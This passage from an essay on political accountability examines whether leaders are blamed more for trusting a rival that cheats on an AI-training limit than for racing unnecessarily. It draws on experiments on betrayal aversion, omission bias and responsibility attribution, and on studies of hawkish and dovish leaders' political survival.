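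Someone else's deliberate wrong is also a weaker excuse for a person whose job was to guard against it. A night watchman who leaves the warehouse unlocked cannot excuse himself by blaming the burglar. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the law does not usually hold people liable for failing to prevent harm, except those who have a special status, have undertaken to protect others or created the danger. All three exceptions could apply to a president. Defending the country is part of the office, he may have promised that inspectors would catch any cheating, and he told American developers to stop while the rival carried on.

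Warnings make his position worse. In the debate over an AI agreement, his opponents would bring up the National Institute for Public Policy's complaints about China's trade record. If China then cheated, they would only have to quote their own speeches. In Chockler and Halpern's terms, they would argue that he should have put the chance of cheating at 60 per cent rather than 10.

Some evidence suggests that people still blame an earlier actor when a later one does wrong on purpose. In another of Carro and Lagnado's experiments, a developer found during testing that its AI system could attack banks, but released it anyway to beat its competitors. A malicious user then told the system to hack into bank accounts. On the same 100-point scale, participants rated the user's blame at 88 and the developer's at 78. They thought the developer was best placed to foresee the harm, and judged it about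 as harshly in a version where it had never run the tests.

The two ratings add up to far more than 100, so they did not divide a fixed amount of blame between the user and the developer. Some formal measures do divide a fixed total. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the Shapley value, which adds the parties one at a time, in every possible order, and gives each the average difference it makes. On that measure, the trusting leader and the cheating rival get 1/2 each, and the five racers still get 1/5 each. The trusting leader's share is still larger than each racer's, but by a smaller margin.

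However, Carro and Lagnado's result does not show that either error draws more blame. The developer resembles a president who ignored warnings about a rival, but it is even more like a president who races, and it was blamed even though it beat its competitors. The experiment doesn't show how much of that blame would have reached a head of government who had urged the developer on.

### When a race has an author

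Harm from a race is easier to trace to a leader who starts it than to one who joins it. If four other countries race only because the first one did, its leader could have prevented the race by holding back, and her degree of responsibility rises from 1/5 to 1. Dates help to show who started it. If the Chinese crash programme begins a month after the White House refuses Beijing's offer, the president will have to explain the timing.

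A leader who comes to power after the race has begun has a better excuse. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) describes a man who braked at a yellow light and was hit from behind by a lorry. The lorry was so heavy that its driver could not have prevented the collision even by braking. A president who inherits a race between several countries can say that he, like the lorry driver, could not have prevented the harm, but he loses that excuse if he sharply escalates the race.

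Chockler and Halpern suggest giving each choice a weight, which can account for escalation. A party's score is then its own weight divided by the sum of that weight and the smallest total weight of the other choices that would have to change. If effort is the weight and one of the five racers puts in six times as much as each of the others, its score is 6/(6 + 4), or 0.6, and each of the others scores 0.1. Participants in the triangle experiment likewise blamed players more for larger mistakes, even when the size made no difference to the team's result. Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2013), in *Attributing Responsibility*, also conclude that people sometimes hold individuals responsible whose contribution made no relevant difference.

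The president's score also depends heavily on which harm people ask about. Other countries might well have caused some AI disaster sooner or later, but they would not have caused this blackout, in these states, with an American system whose tests were skipped under an American order. If voters ask about the blackout, and the order was the reason for the skipped tests, the president scores 1 even if many countries are racing. His defenders will therefore prefer to talk about AI disasters in general.

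For a disaster that either of two racing countries could have caused alone, the president's score depends on how likely voters think it is that China would have held back. He scores 1 if they are certain it would have, and 1/2 if they are certain it would have raced anyway. Voters who put the chance of Chinese restraint at 60 per cent should give him 0.8, and those who put it at 10 per cent should give him 0.55. The president therefore has an incentive to insist that China was always going to race, and Lagnado and colleagues suspect that people are good at constructing causal stories that favour their own side of a dispute.

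## Why betrayal is judged more harshly than an equal loss

Even if voters could see both errors equally clearly and trace each to the president, they might still punish the trust error more because of betrayal aversion, the tendency to dislike a loss caused by broken trust more than an equal loss caused by chance. Economists have measured this aversion with small sums of money. Their measurements don't apply directly to a cheated president, because he only trusted the rival that did the betraying.

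### A bet on a person and a bet on marbles

In *Trust, risk and betrayal* (2004), Bohnet and Zeckhauser tested whether people treat trusting a stranger as just another gamble, using 145 students in the Boston area. In their trust game, the first player could choose a safe $10 each for themselves and a stranger, or let the stranger decide. The stranger could give them both $15, or take $22 and leave the first player with $8. A matching game of chance offered both players the same sums, but a marble drawn from an urn determined which of the two risky outcomes they got. Another group made the same bet with no second person.

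The researchers asked each first player for a minimum acceptable probability, the lowest chance of getting the $15 at which they would give up the safe $10. The true chance was already fixed, but the players did not know it. In the trust game, it was the share of strangers in the session who had chosen to split fairly. In the other games, it was written on a slip in a sealed envelope taped to the blackboard. A player took the risk if the true chance was at least as high as their minimum, and got $10 otherwise. Players could not improve their odds by lying about their minimum.

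Nine of the 31 strangers split fairly, so the urn held 29 white marbles out of 100. A player who cared only about average winnings should accept any chance above 2 in 7, or about 0.29.

| Game | First players | Average minimum | Median minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger decides | 31 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Chance decides, with the same sums for a second person | 29 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Chance decides, with no second person | 25 | 0.37 | 0.30 |

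Players demanded much better odds when a person decided the outcome than when a draw from an urn did. The odds they demanded differed little between the two games of chance, which suggests that they were not just reacting to what somebody else might earn.

We can roughly convert the gap into dollars. If p is a player's minimum, the bad outcome feels worth b dollars, where 15p + (1 − p)b = 10. For the marble draw, p is 0.32 and b is about $7.60, close to the actual $8. For betrayal, p is 0.54 and b is only about $4.10. Compared with the safe $10, being cheated out of $2 felt about two and a half times as bad as losing it in a marble draw. This assumes that players valued money in proportion to its amount and that betrayal changed only how the bad outcome felt.

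Bohnet and Zeckhauser admit that their data fit other explanations. Players may have disliked giving up control, having to assess a stranger, or owing their winnings to somebody's kindness. The researchers favour betrayal as the explanation because, in separate experiments, employers paid to punish workers who had taken a generous wage and then shirked. A dislike of losing control would not explain that. However, nobody in those experiments punished the employers for having been generous.

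### Later experiments

In *Betrayal Aversion* (2008), Bohnet, Greig and colleagues repeated the experiment with 688 more students in Brazil, China, Oman, Switzerland and Turkey. In the combined data from these countries and the United States, people again demanded better odds when a person decided. The difference was statistically significant in four of the six countries and largest in Oman. The samples were fairly small, so the lack of significance in the other two is weak evidence that those countries differ.

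The effect looks smaller when the same people play both games. Aimone, Ball and King-Casas (2015), in *The Betrayal Aversion Elicitation Task*, had 56 students state the minimum odds they would accept with a person and with a chance device. They told the students that the odds in both games came from the same pool of partners, which removed a possible source of the earlier gap. The average minimum was 53.5 per cent for a person and 49.4 per cent for chance, a gap of about 4 points, compared with 22 in Boston.

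The students varied widely around the average. About 45 per cent were averse to betrayal and demanded 24 more points from a person than from chance. Another 32 per cent demanded 21 more points from chance than from a person, and the rest made no distinction. If voters are similarly divided, a betrayal would enrage some of them and leave many others no angrier than an accident would. The penalty for a president would then depend on which of these voters he needed.

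*Betrayal aversion versus principled trustfulness* (Fetchenhauer and Dunning, 2011) reports a result that seems to contradict the Boston finding. Dunning and his colleagues had earlier shown that many people trust strangers despite low expectations, but those people were guessing the odds. This time, the researchers told Cornell University students the true odds. Each student had $5 and could keep it or give it to a stranger, who would receive $20 and either return $10 or keep everything. Each student also decided whether to stake $5 on a lottery with the same chance of paying $10.

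| Chance of getting $10 | Trusted the stranger | Took the lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 46% | 54% | 29% |
| 80% | 70% | 78% |

At the lower odds, nearly twice as many students chose the stranger as chose the lottery, although betrayal aversion should have made the stranger less attractive. At the higher odds, the difference was not statistically significant.

Fetchenhauer and Dunning think both findings can be right. The Boston players named their conditions in advance and were thinking about strangers in general. The Cornell students already had a particular partner, and refusing meant openly treating that person as untrustworthy. In another of their studies, over 60 per cent of participants handed over their money when they had already been paired with someone, but only about 35 per cent did so when they would be paired after handing it over.

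Another difference between the experiments is that the stranger got nothing if a Cornell student refused, but still got $10 if someone in Boston did. The Cornell students may therefore have trusted out of generosity. Fetchenhauer and Dunning doubt this, citing other researchers' data in which people gambled about equally often, 46 and 48 per cent of the time, whether playing safe left the other person with nothing or with an equal share.

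The two situations resemble those of a president and his voters. A president at a summit faces a particular counterpart and may find it awkward to reject a personal assurance. Voters see the rival from a distance and don't feel that awkwardness, so they may not accept it as an excuse when the agreement fails.

How much a betrayal hurts also depends on whether the victim knows about it. Aimone and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which 46 per cent of investors chose not to learn whether a partner had personally betrayed them. If voters are like those investors, ambiguous readings from a data centre would do less political damage than a whistleblower's photographs, even if the lost advantage were the same.

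### Airbags that kill

In *Safety First?*, Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff (2011) ran five experiments on betrayal by safety products that sometimes cause the harm they should prevent. Time magazine describes one in which participants chose between two cars. In a serious accident, drivers of one car had a 2 per cent chance of dying from the crash. Drivers of the other had a 1 per cent chance of dying from the crash and a further 0.01 per cent chance of dying because of the airbag.

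In 10,000 serious accidents, 200 people would die in the first car and 101 in the second, including one killed by the force of the airbag. Yet participants who learned that the airbag itself could kill were more likely to choose the first car, accepting 99 more deaths overall to avoid one that felt like a betrayal.

The reaction weakened when the airbag would merely fail to open. Graphs of the risks and positive imagery also weakened it. People chose the safer option more often when deciding for somebody else. A president decides for other people, so he may be calmer about the risk of betrayal than the citizens who will judge him.

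Either error could be compared to the deadly airbag. An arms agreement is a safety product, and when a rival secretly breaks it, it fails to protect people, much like an airbag that doesn't open. A government that races also does so to protect its people, but if an American AI system built to keep the country ahead of China shuts down American power grids, the protection itself has caused the harm. On this reading, the study's findings suggest that people would be angrier about the racing error. Critics of the agreement could answer that it did more than fail, because it stopped American developers while China carried on.

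An earlier study by Koehler and Gershoff comes closer to measuring blame. Bohnet and colleagues report that its participants felt worse about intentional betrayals than about accidental failures with the same consequences, and set larger hypothetical punishments for them. According to Aimone and colleagues, people also saw treason as a greater betrayal when committed by a military officer than by an orchestra conductor, because the officer had a duty to protect. They always condemned the betrayer. Voters would condemn the president on the same grounds only if they felt he had betrayed them by neglecting his own duty to protect, and they could feel that about either error.

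Scholars dispute whether betrayal aversion is a mistake. In *betrayal aversion is reasonable*, a reply to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, Koehler and Gershoff (2005) accepted his view that people often rely on moral rules of thumb, but defended the aversion to betrayal. *Beneficial Betrayal Aversion* gives one argument for it. Its experiments suggest that when investors mind being betrayed, the people they trust take this into account and return money more often, so trusting pays better on average than it would in a group where nobody minded.

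This benefit probably doesn't extend to governments. A state that breaks an agreement to gain a military advantage is unlikely to stop because American voters would be hurt, and it loses nothing if they punish their president. The aversion can also be expensive. Aimone and colleagues cite experiments in which people in the role of managers often paid more to rule out betrayal by subordinates than the betrayals could have cost them.

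### Looking foolish

People who lose money to a cheat often feel stupid as well as unlucky. Vohs, Baumeister and Chin (2007), in *Feeling Duped*, attribute this to the victim's own part in the loss. Someone who wires money to a swindler had to agree to it, whereas someone whose house burns down after a lightning strike did nothing to cause the fire. Vohs and her colleagues coined the word "sugrophobia" for the fear of being a sucker.

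Effron and Miller (2011) tested part of this idea in *Reducing Exposure to Trust-Related Risks to Avoid Self-Blame*. Participants were less willing to invest in a company that might fail through fraud than in one that might fail because too few customers wanted its product, although the financial risk was the same. How much they expected to blame themselves helped explain the difference. In a later experiment, participants who actually lost points blamed themselves more when the loss violated their trust.

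Other people may judge a cheated president the same way. His opponents will replay pictures of him at the signing ceremony, agreeing to the arrangement that the rival exploited. The public may then conclude that he is a poor judge of rivals, which matters for his next decision as well as the last one.

Voters can reasonably conclude that a betrayed leader is a poor judge of rivals. Suppose half of all leaders are good judges, whose partners cheat 10 per cent of the time, and half are poor judges, whose partners cheat 40 per cent of the time. After one betrayal, the chance that a leader is a poor judge rises from 50 to 80 per cent. But a leader who turned away a sincere rival has also misjudged it. If voters knew about both mistakes, as we assume here, they would have grounds to doubt both leaders. Humiliation could still make misplaced trust seem worse, since nobody has made a fool of the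 leader who refused.

### Judging a decision by how it ended

People rate a decision as worse when it ends badly, even if they know everything the decision-maker knew. This is called outcome bias. Baron and Hershey (1988) demonstrated it in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*. In one of their cases, a man with a heart condition could have a bypass operation that would relieve his pain and probably lengthen his life, but 8 per cent of patients die from the operation. His physician decided to go ahead. Participants rated this decision more favourably when they were told that the operation succeeded than when they were told that the man died.

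Participants already knew the odds, so they learned nothing about them from the result. Those who were asked said that outcomes should not affect such ratings, but their own ratings varied with the outcome.

Outcome bias alone does not make people judge one error more harshly than the other, because both end in harm. But Baron and Hershey also found that in gambles for money, people thought better of a choice when the rejected option turned out poorly. Voters who have suffered a betrayal can easily imagine that racing would have gone better. After a racing error, they find the comparison harder to make, and a president can tell them the rejected agreement would have failed.

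### If only

In 1986 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller set out norm theory, which concerns what people compare an event with. When something bad follows an unusual choice, people easily imagine the usual one and think "if only". Where states normally compete, an agreement to stop is the unusual choice, so if it fails, voters can quickly picture what would have happened if American developers had never stopped.

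But regret and blame do not always go together. Kahneman and Miller asked people about two drivers who each picked up a hitchhiker and were robbed. Mr Jones almost never gave lifts, while Mr Smith often did. Most respondents (88 per cent) thought Mr Jones would feel more regret, but 77 per cent thought others would criticise Mr Smith more severely.

The unusual choice thus produced more regret, and the risky habit drew more criticism. This suggests that a betrayal would do more damage to a president with a record of trusting rivals, while a cautious president who trusted once might expect some leniency. The example supports the idea that people criticise misplaced trust, but it can't show that they criticise it more than misplaced suspicion, because it doesn't include a driver who refused a ride to an honest man.

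Omission bias, the tendency to judge a harmful act more severely than an equally harmful failure to act, may partly explain why betrayal is judged more harshly than an equal loss. In *Omission and Commission in Judgment and Choice* (1991), Spranca, Minsk and Baron described a tennis player who wants his opponent to fall ill before a match. He either recommends a dish that he knows will make the opponent sick, or says nothing when the opponent orders it. Many participants thought the recommendation was worse, although the player wanted the same result in both cases.

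Both errors involve an act and an omission. The trusting president signed an agreement and then failed to build the systems that might have stopped the attack. The racing president ordered developers to hurry and failed to accept an offer. Omission bias makes the racing error look worse if voters mainly remember the order, and the trust error look worse if they mainly remember the signature. Each side will say its own president merely declined to do something dangerous.

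### A test at equal harm

Most of these experiments measured what risks people would take themselves, or how they felt about their own losses. Baron and Hershey asked participants to judge other people, but those people were physicians, patients and gamblers rather than political leaders. A voter who hates being cheated might still forgive a leader who was cheated, or might condemn him for risking a small betrayal even if she would have taken the same risk.

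*A Preference for War*, by Gottfried and Trager, uses a survey experiment to measure how people judge a president. A large national sample of American adults read a story in which the United States and Russia claim the same Arctic territory. The researchers randomly varied how aggressively the foreign leader spoke, whether the dispute ended in a settlement or a war, and how much territory each country got. Respondents then said whether they approved of the president's handling of the dispute.

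Because these features varied independently, the researchers could compare cases where the president got the same result in different ways. Aggressive foreign rhetoric raised approval of the president after a successful war by 18 percentage points. It also lowered approval of compromises that gave the United States less than half. Americans judged their president partly by the rival's conduct, even when he gained the same amount of territory. But the story contained no broken promise, so it did not test betrayal.

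The same method could test the claim about AI. Each respondent would read one of four stories. In all four, a Chinese AI system escapes its developers' control and shuts down American hospitals, killing 2,000 people. The disaster needs to be identical because an attack from abroad might rally people behind the president, while an accident at home would not. Every story would also say that, before the decision, intelligence agencies had put the chance that China would comply at 50 per cent.

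| The president | What respondents learn about China |
|---|---|
| Signs a limit on AI training and keeps to it | It secretly broke the limit to build the system |
| Signs the limit and keeps to it | It kept to the limit, and a permitted system went wrong |
| Refuses the limit and races | It would have kept to the limit, and built the system only in response |
| Refuses the limit and races | It would have broken the limit and built the system anyway |

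If the claim is right, the penalty will be larger in the first story than in the third. If it is also larger in the first than in the second, the betrayal adds blame beyond the blame for holding back. If respondents judge the third and fourth stories the same way, they are ignoring what the rival would have done, and a president who races gains little from proving that his rival was dishonest.

Some respondents should judge the president before they hear about any cheating or disaster, because signing and refusing may not be equally popular. Suppose 55 per cent approve of the president who signs and 50 per cent of the one who refuses. After the disaster, approval is 30 per cent for the president who signed and was cheated, and 35 per cent for the one who refused and raced. That is a gap of only 5 points, but the cheated president has lost 25 points and the other 15. With 1,000 people in each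 of the four groups, the margin of error on that 10-point difference would be about 6 points, so the survey could detect it.

Another group of respondents could stop reading after the cheating is discovered but before anyone dies. Any fall in their approval of the president would measure the effect of the humiliation alone. The researchers should also ask whether respondents would vote for him again, since people can disapprove of a decision and still vote for the leader who made it.

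## How political competition turns an error into a penalty

Disapproval does a president little harm unless voters have somebody they would rather elect. How much an error hurts him therefore depends partly on whether the opposition would have acted differently and whether it said so beforehand. Researchers who study this usually divide leaders into hawks, who favour confrontation with a rival, and doves, who favour cooperation.

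### Choosing a party after a betrayal

*The Politics of Risking Peace* (Schultz 2005) models a government that must decide whether to risk cooperating with a rival it distrusts. Two states interact over two periods, and at first neither knows whether the other's preferences make mutual cooperation possible. In one state, the government competes with an opposition party, and voters know which party is more hawkish on average. They watch the first period, then choose who will govern in the second.

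An example with invented numbers, much simpler than Schultz's model, shows why a betrayal might change voters' choice. Suppose the country loses 6 in a race, whether or not the rival wanted one, 10 if it is cheated, and nothing if both sides hold back. In the second period, the dovish party would hold back 70 per cent of the time and the hawkish party 20 per cent. The loss voters should expect from each party depends on how likely they think the rival is to comply.

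| Chance that the rival complies | Expected loss under the dovish party | Expected loss under the hawkish party |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, before the first period | 5.3 | 5.8 |
| 10%, after a betrayal | 8.1 | 6.6 |
| 90%, if voters learn that the rival is honest | 2.5 | 5.0 |

Voters start with a slight preference for the doves but want the hawks after a betrayal. They can change their minds without being angry, because they have learned something about the rival and now want a government that is less likely to hold back again. A dovish president could lose office this way even if every voter agreed that he had taken a sensible risk.

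A hawkish president who made the same mistake would probably survive it. By cooperating, he has shown that he is more moderate than most of his party. Suppose voters now expect him to hold back 35 per cent of the time. Their expected loss under him is about 7.1, still less than the 8.1 they would expect under the doves. An extreme hawk would be safer still, but he doesn't want to cooperate. Schultz concludes that when trust is low and continued conflict is damaging, the leader most likely to start cooperating is a moderate hawk, someone with moderate preferences from the more hawkish party.

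The last row of the table shows the effect of a racing error. If voters found out that the rival would have complied, they would prefer the dovish party by 2.5, while a betrayal makes them prefer the hawks by 1.5. With these numbers, a hawkish president has more to fear from a racing error than a dovish one has from a betrayal, provided that voters learn of the error. But they usually won't. Their estimate of the chance that the rival would have complied may stay near 50 per cent, or they may lower it because they take the rival's crash programme as evidence of bad faith. Once it drops below 40 per cent, they prefer the hawks, and the race that the president started helps to re-elect him.

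Schultz also finds that doves are better at getting a rival to cooperate in the short run, but cooperation is most likely to last if a hawk began it. Changes of government may be part of the reason. A dovish successor has little reason to leave an agreement that the hawkish party signed, whereas hawks who inherit an agreement from doves may want to leave it.

A dove's weak position at home can even help him abroad. *Hawks, Doves, and International Cooperation* argues that adversaries have an incentive to concede more to doves who face a hawkish opposition, because a dove who wins no concessions may lose office to a hawk. Beijing might keep to a limit on AI training partly to keep a friendly president in the White House. But that motive gives Beijing no reason to avoid cheating that American voters would discover only after he had left office.

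### Why voters believe a hawk who wants an agreement

Voters cannot read the intelligence reports behind a president's decision, so they have to judge an agreement partly by who proposes it. *To Agree or Not to Agree* (Goldfien 2025) sets out the usual account of why this favours hawks. A dove may propose cooperation because conditions are right or because he always wants to cooperate, and voters can't tell which. A hawk would rather not cooperate, so when he proposes an agreement, voters infer that he has good grounds.

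Suppose conditions favour an agreement half the time. A dove proposes one in 90 per cent of the favourable cases and 60 per cent of the unfavourable ones. A hawk is choosier, with 40 and 5 per cent. If a dove makes the proposal, the chance that conditions are favourable is 60 per cent. If a hawk makes it, the chance is 89 per cent. (These numbers are also invented.)

Survey experiments support the idea that hawks have an advantage. Goldfien cites work by the political scientists Michaela Mattes and Jessica Weeks, who asked how voters react when a president tries to improve relations with a rival. Respondents had more confidence in the attempt when a hawk made it, and were more likely to see him as a moderate. The hawk kept his advantage whether the attempt succeeded or failed.

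A dove who wrongly trusts a rival should therefore expect to lose more support than a hawk who makes the same mistake, even if the rival broke the same promise and did the same damage. But an attempt to improve relations can fail without the rival secretly breaking an agreement. The advantage of hawks over doves also doesn't show whether either would have lost more support by wrongly refusing the rival's offer than by wrongly trusting it.

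Hawks and doves may both have political reasons to move away from their usual positions. According to Goldfien, diplomacy can bring a leader from a hawkish party closer to the political centre, while a dove may take a harder line to avoid looking soft on national security. In an AI race, a dovish president might therefore refuse an offer he privately believes is sincere. He would be making the racing error, but the hawks who might otherwise attack him would have urged him to refuse.

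In *A model of conflict and leadership*, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues (2022) find that elections naturally favour ideological hawks when voters know neither a politician's ideology nor ability. They argue that bringing a third party such as the United Nations into the negotiations can then benefit both sides.

### A warning on the record

An opposition party risks little by warning that a rival country will cheat on an agreement, because few voters will remember the warning at the next election if the country complies. If it cheats, the party can replay a clip of the warning and offer voters an alternative to the president, someone who would not have signed.

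People who oppose a race can issue warnings too, but they have to choose them carefully. Suppose a senator says that Beijing would honour a limit on AI training, and the president refuses the limit anyway. Later events are unlikely to prove her right. If she instead predicts that hurried testing will cause a blackout, and a blackout follows, a recording of her warning would be as damaging to the president as any warning about betrayal. But her best attack would then be about the hurried testing, so the president could answer that he should have supervised the developers better, without having to defend his refusal of the limit.

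The opposition must also have disagreed with the decision when it was made. If both parties called for speed because neither wanted to look weak on China, neither can easily accuse the other after an accident. Broad support can give an agreement the same protection. If 80 senators voted for a treaty that China later broke, many of the president's natural critics would have to explain their own votes. The other 20 could still criticize the president freely, as could any presidential candidate who had never served in Congress.

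A president's earlier statements can also be used against him. Political scientists use the term "audience costs" for the support a leader loses at home by failing to carry out a public threat to another country. In *Backing Out or Backing In*, Levy, McKoy and colleagues (2015) tested whether leaders also lose support for breaking a promise to stay out of a conflict. They divided 2,226 respondents into six groups and told them all that one country had invaded another. In some versions, the president threatened to send troops if the attack continued, then did not. In others, he said the United States would stay out, then sent troops.

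The president lost support for both reversals, but more for abandoning a threat than for breaking a promise to stay out. Respondents were more forgiving when he said that new information had changed his mind, especially after an abandoned threat. With that explanation, they rewarded him for dropping the threat.

A president who signs an AI agreement will probably threaten to end American restraint if China cheats. If the cheating is discovered and he does nothing, he will have abandoned his threat as well as misjudged China. He might limit the damage by immediately ordering developers back to work and publishing the evidence. That would end his policy of restraint, but for a reason he had announced in advance. The experiment involved troops and measured reactions to a president who broke his own word, so it can't show how much support a president would lose for trusting a rival's promise.

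### Wrong alone and wrong in company

Voters find it hard to judge a single decision about a secretive rival, so they may compare their leader with others. Business managers face a similar comparison. Scharfstein and Stein (1990) show in *Herd Behavior and Investment* that managers who worry about their reputations may copy other managers' investments and ignore substantial information of their own. This copying is inefficient for society but can be rational for the manager.

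*Reputational Herding* (Inés Moreno de Barreda, 2011) summarises the model, in which managers are either smart or dumb and employers try to find out which. Smart managers each observe part of the same truth, whereas dumb managers observe unrelated noise. Even smart managers can't fully predict an investment's value, so they sometimes fail, but they tend to fail together. A manager who loses money on the same investment as everyone else might therefore still be smart. For the same financial result, employers think better of a manager who made the same choice as the others.

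A small calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose the leaders of two allied countries each judge whether a Chinese offer is sincere. Half of all leaders are good judges, who all reach the same conclusion and are right 70 per cent of the time. The rest are poor judges, who guess independently and are right half the time. Voters eventually learn whether the offer was sincere, and assume that each leader followed his own judgement. The table gives voters' estimate of the chance that a leader is a good judge.

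| | The other leader was right | The other leader was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| This leader was right | 64% | 47% |
| This leader was wrong | 20% | 53% |

A leader looks far worse if he is wrong alone than if the other leader makes the same mistake. Sharing a mistake even does more for his reputation than being right alone, because a leader with good judgment would agree with the other more often. If voters knew that leaders copied one another, they would learn less from agreement, and these differences in reputation would shrink.

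In this example, good judges always agree. In *Herd Behavior and Investment*, a comment on the original paper, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) show that managers in the model can have a reason to copy others even without this correlation, except in degenerate cases. One reason is that a manager wants the market to think he received the information most likely to be correct, and an earlier manager's choice is a clue to what that information was.

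An American president might speed up AI development as his predecessor did, while the opposition wants to go faster and other governments spend heavily on their own developers. If the race ends in disaster, voters have little reason to think that he judged worse than everyone else. But a president who alone accepts Beijing's offer and is then cheated is in the position of the leader with 20 per cent. Even if his intelligence agencies privately tell him that the offer is sincere, he may refuse it to protect his reputation, much as a manager in the model ignores what he knows.

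If thirty governments sign a limit on AI training and China deceives all of them, each leader can point to 29 others who made the same mistake. Racing therefore has to be the norm before herding makes it draw less blame than restraint.

Scharfstein and Stein wrote about firms and the stock market, where an employer can compare an investment manager with dozens of others who faced similar choices. Voters have very few leaders to compare with a president, and even fewer in a contest between the United States and China. They are probably more likely to compare a president with his domestic opponent than with a foreign head of government.

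### Which leaders lose office

In *When Doves Cry*, Colaresi (2004) tested whether leaders lost power between 1950 and 1990 after a rival failed to return their cooperation. Leaders count as doves in the study only if they offered cooperation and the rival did not return it, and as hawks if they took a harder line.

Colaresi used event history analysis, which follows people over time until something happens to them, in this case losing power. The method estimates the chance that a leader who has lasted this long will fall in the next period. Small differences in this chance add up. With a 2 per cent risk each month, a leader has a 62 per cent chance of lasting two years. With a 3 per cent risk, the chance is 48 per cent. (These percentages only illustrate the method.)

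The study found strong evidence that doves suffer electorally within rivalries. Colaresi concludes that leaders have a domestic incentive to keep a rivalry going, which is close to what the claim about AI predicts. However, unreciprocated cooperation covers more than the trust error. A leader whose friendly gesture the rival ignores has lost less than one whose rival signed a treaty and secretly built a weapon. If leaders lose support over an ignored gesture, they might lose more over a betrayal.

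Leaders also choose when to make these offers, which could distort the result in either direction. A leader already in trouble might gamble on a peace initiative and then lose office because of the earlier trouble. But Goldfien reports research suggesting that dovish leaders may wait until they are comfortably ahead in the polls before pursuing diplomacy. If only secure doves take the risk, their records would understate the penalty for an average dove.

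A more serious problem is that the hawks in such a comparison include leaders who were right to take a hard line. Take the earlier example of a hundred proposals, in which leaders refused 60 offers and 36 of those refusals were racing errors. Suppose that 30 per cent of leaders lose office after either a trust error or a racing error, but only 10 per cent do after refusing a rival that would have cheated. Of the leaders who refused, 22 per cent would lose office, compared with 30 per cent of those whose trust was betrayed. Doves would seem to be punished more, even though voters punished the two errors equally. Colaresi's comparison can't rule this out because it doesn't measure blame for racing errors.

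Doves may also lose office simply because the world has become dangerous. In *The Relationships between Political Survival and Crisis Initiation*, on The Journal of Politics Blog, the political scientist Jeff Carter describes his study of leaders between 1919 and 2001, whom he classified by their general willingness to use military force. A leader's fear of losing office can affect whether he starts a crisis, and a crisis can affect whether he keeps his office, so Carter estimated both effects together.

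Doves were more likely than hawks to lose power only when conditions such as an international rivalry or a territorial dispute made it likely that their country would start a crisis. Leaders who came to power under those conditions also tended to be more hawkish than those they replaced. Carter's explanation is that people who face a foreign threat prefer hawkish leaders.

This suggests another explanation for Colaresi's result. A rival that ignores friendly offers is probably threatening in other ways too, and voters might remove a dove because of that threat, whether or not he ever made an offer. They would then be choosing a leader for dangerous times rather than punishing the dove for trusting the rival. He would still have the same reason to avoid looking weak, since he loses office either way.

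Confrontation is politically risky for leaders too. *Tenure and International Conflict* reports that, among leaders from 1919 to 1992, a higher risk of an international crisis made losing office more likely. Carter's finding is compatible with this if the risk of a crisis shortens leaders' careers in general, especially those of doves. But he also writes that his results are hard to reconcile with the common assumption that domestic audiences punish leaders who start international conflicts.

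Together, these findings suggest that a racing error might help the leader who made it politically. Suppose the White House refuses a sincere offer and China responds with a crash programme. Relations worsen, both militaries go on alert, and American voters look for a leader who will stand up to Beijing. They may choose the hawkish president who caused the danger. But the evidence comes from military crises, and nobody knows whether an AI race would frighten voters in the same way, especially before any visible attack.

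### Leaders who do not face voters

Most of this research assumes that voters can remove a leader at an election, but Goldfien notes that most international rivalries include at least one leader, such as China's, who faces no meaningful electoral check. Goldfien argues that elections determine whether hawks or doves are better placed to make peace. A democratic leader needs the public to believe that cooperation is wise, which helps hawks. Where voters have no power over a leader, public belief matters much less, so a dove who wants to cooperate can do so.

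Authoritarian leaders may still answer to generals, ministers or party officials. Goldfien does not expect these people to favour hawks as voters do, because they usually have experience of foreign affairs and a leader may rely on them for information. A hawk's reputation persuades voters because he knows things they don't, but well-informed officials learn little from it that they could not find out themselves.

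Goldfien tests the argument on two episodes, the end of the Cold War under Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev and the Egyptian-Israeli peace of the late 1970s under Anwar Sadat and Menachem Begin. In both, a hawk in a democracy dealt with a dove in an autocracy. Reagan and Begin needed their hawkish reputations to win support at home, while Gorbachev and Sadat were freer to pursue cooperation boldly. The cases differ in many other ways, which makes the shared pattern more convincing. But both ended in better relations, so they can't show what happens to an authoritarian dove whose rival accepts his concessions and then cheats.

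Goldfien's argument suggests that the blame asymmetry would be weaker for a Chinese leader than for an American president, at least where it depends on voters. In an invented example, the blame shares for the trust error and the racing error are 0.30 and 0.10 in the United States, and 0.06 and 0.02 in China. The trust error draws three times as much blame in both countries, but the gap is 0.20 in the United States and only 0.04 in China. A Chinese leader would therefore have less personal reason to race, but also less to fear from voters if he raced unnecessarily.

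Well-informed officials could still blame a leader more for being cheated than for fueling a race. They may understand a rival better than voters do, but they also cannot observe what the rival would have done if their leader had accepted its offer. If American developers broke a limit that China had kept, a Chinese official who had opposed the agreement could cite his old memorandum against the leader, much as an American senator would cite an old speech. The penalty might be rare and severe. Levy and colleagues note that the consequences for leaders can range from lower popularity to removal from office and, in the worst cases, imprisonment or execution.

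Freedom from voters lets a dove who is eager to cooperate show restraint, but it also protects a hawk who is determined to race. Goldfien finds that democratic hawks make attractive partners because they can win support at home, and authoritarian doves do because they pursue diplomacy more eagerly. An agreement on AI would be easiest to reach if the United States were led by a hawk willing to sign it and China by a dove, but neither government can choose the other's leader.

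## Who was blamed in past arms races and broken agreements

Colaresi's statistics could not separate leaders whom a rival had ignored from leaders whom a rival had cheated. Historical cases sometimes can, because defectors, inspectors or archives later revealed what the rival was doing. At Munich in 1938, in North Korea in 1994 and under the 1972 ban on biological weapons, governments relied on a promise that the other side broke. In the "missile gap" of the late 1950s and before the Iraq war of 2003, they feared weapons that did not exist. The record is mixed on whether the leaders who trusted too much suffered more than those who feared too much, as they should have if voters cared mainly about the direction of an error.

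### Munich and Norway

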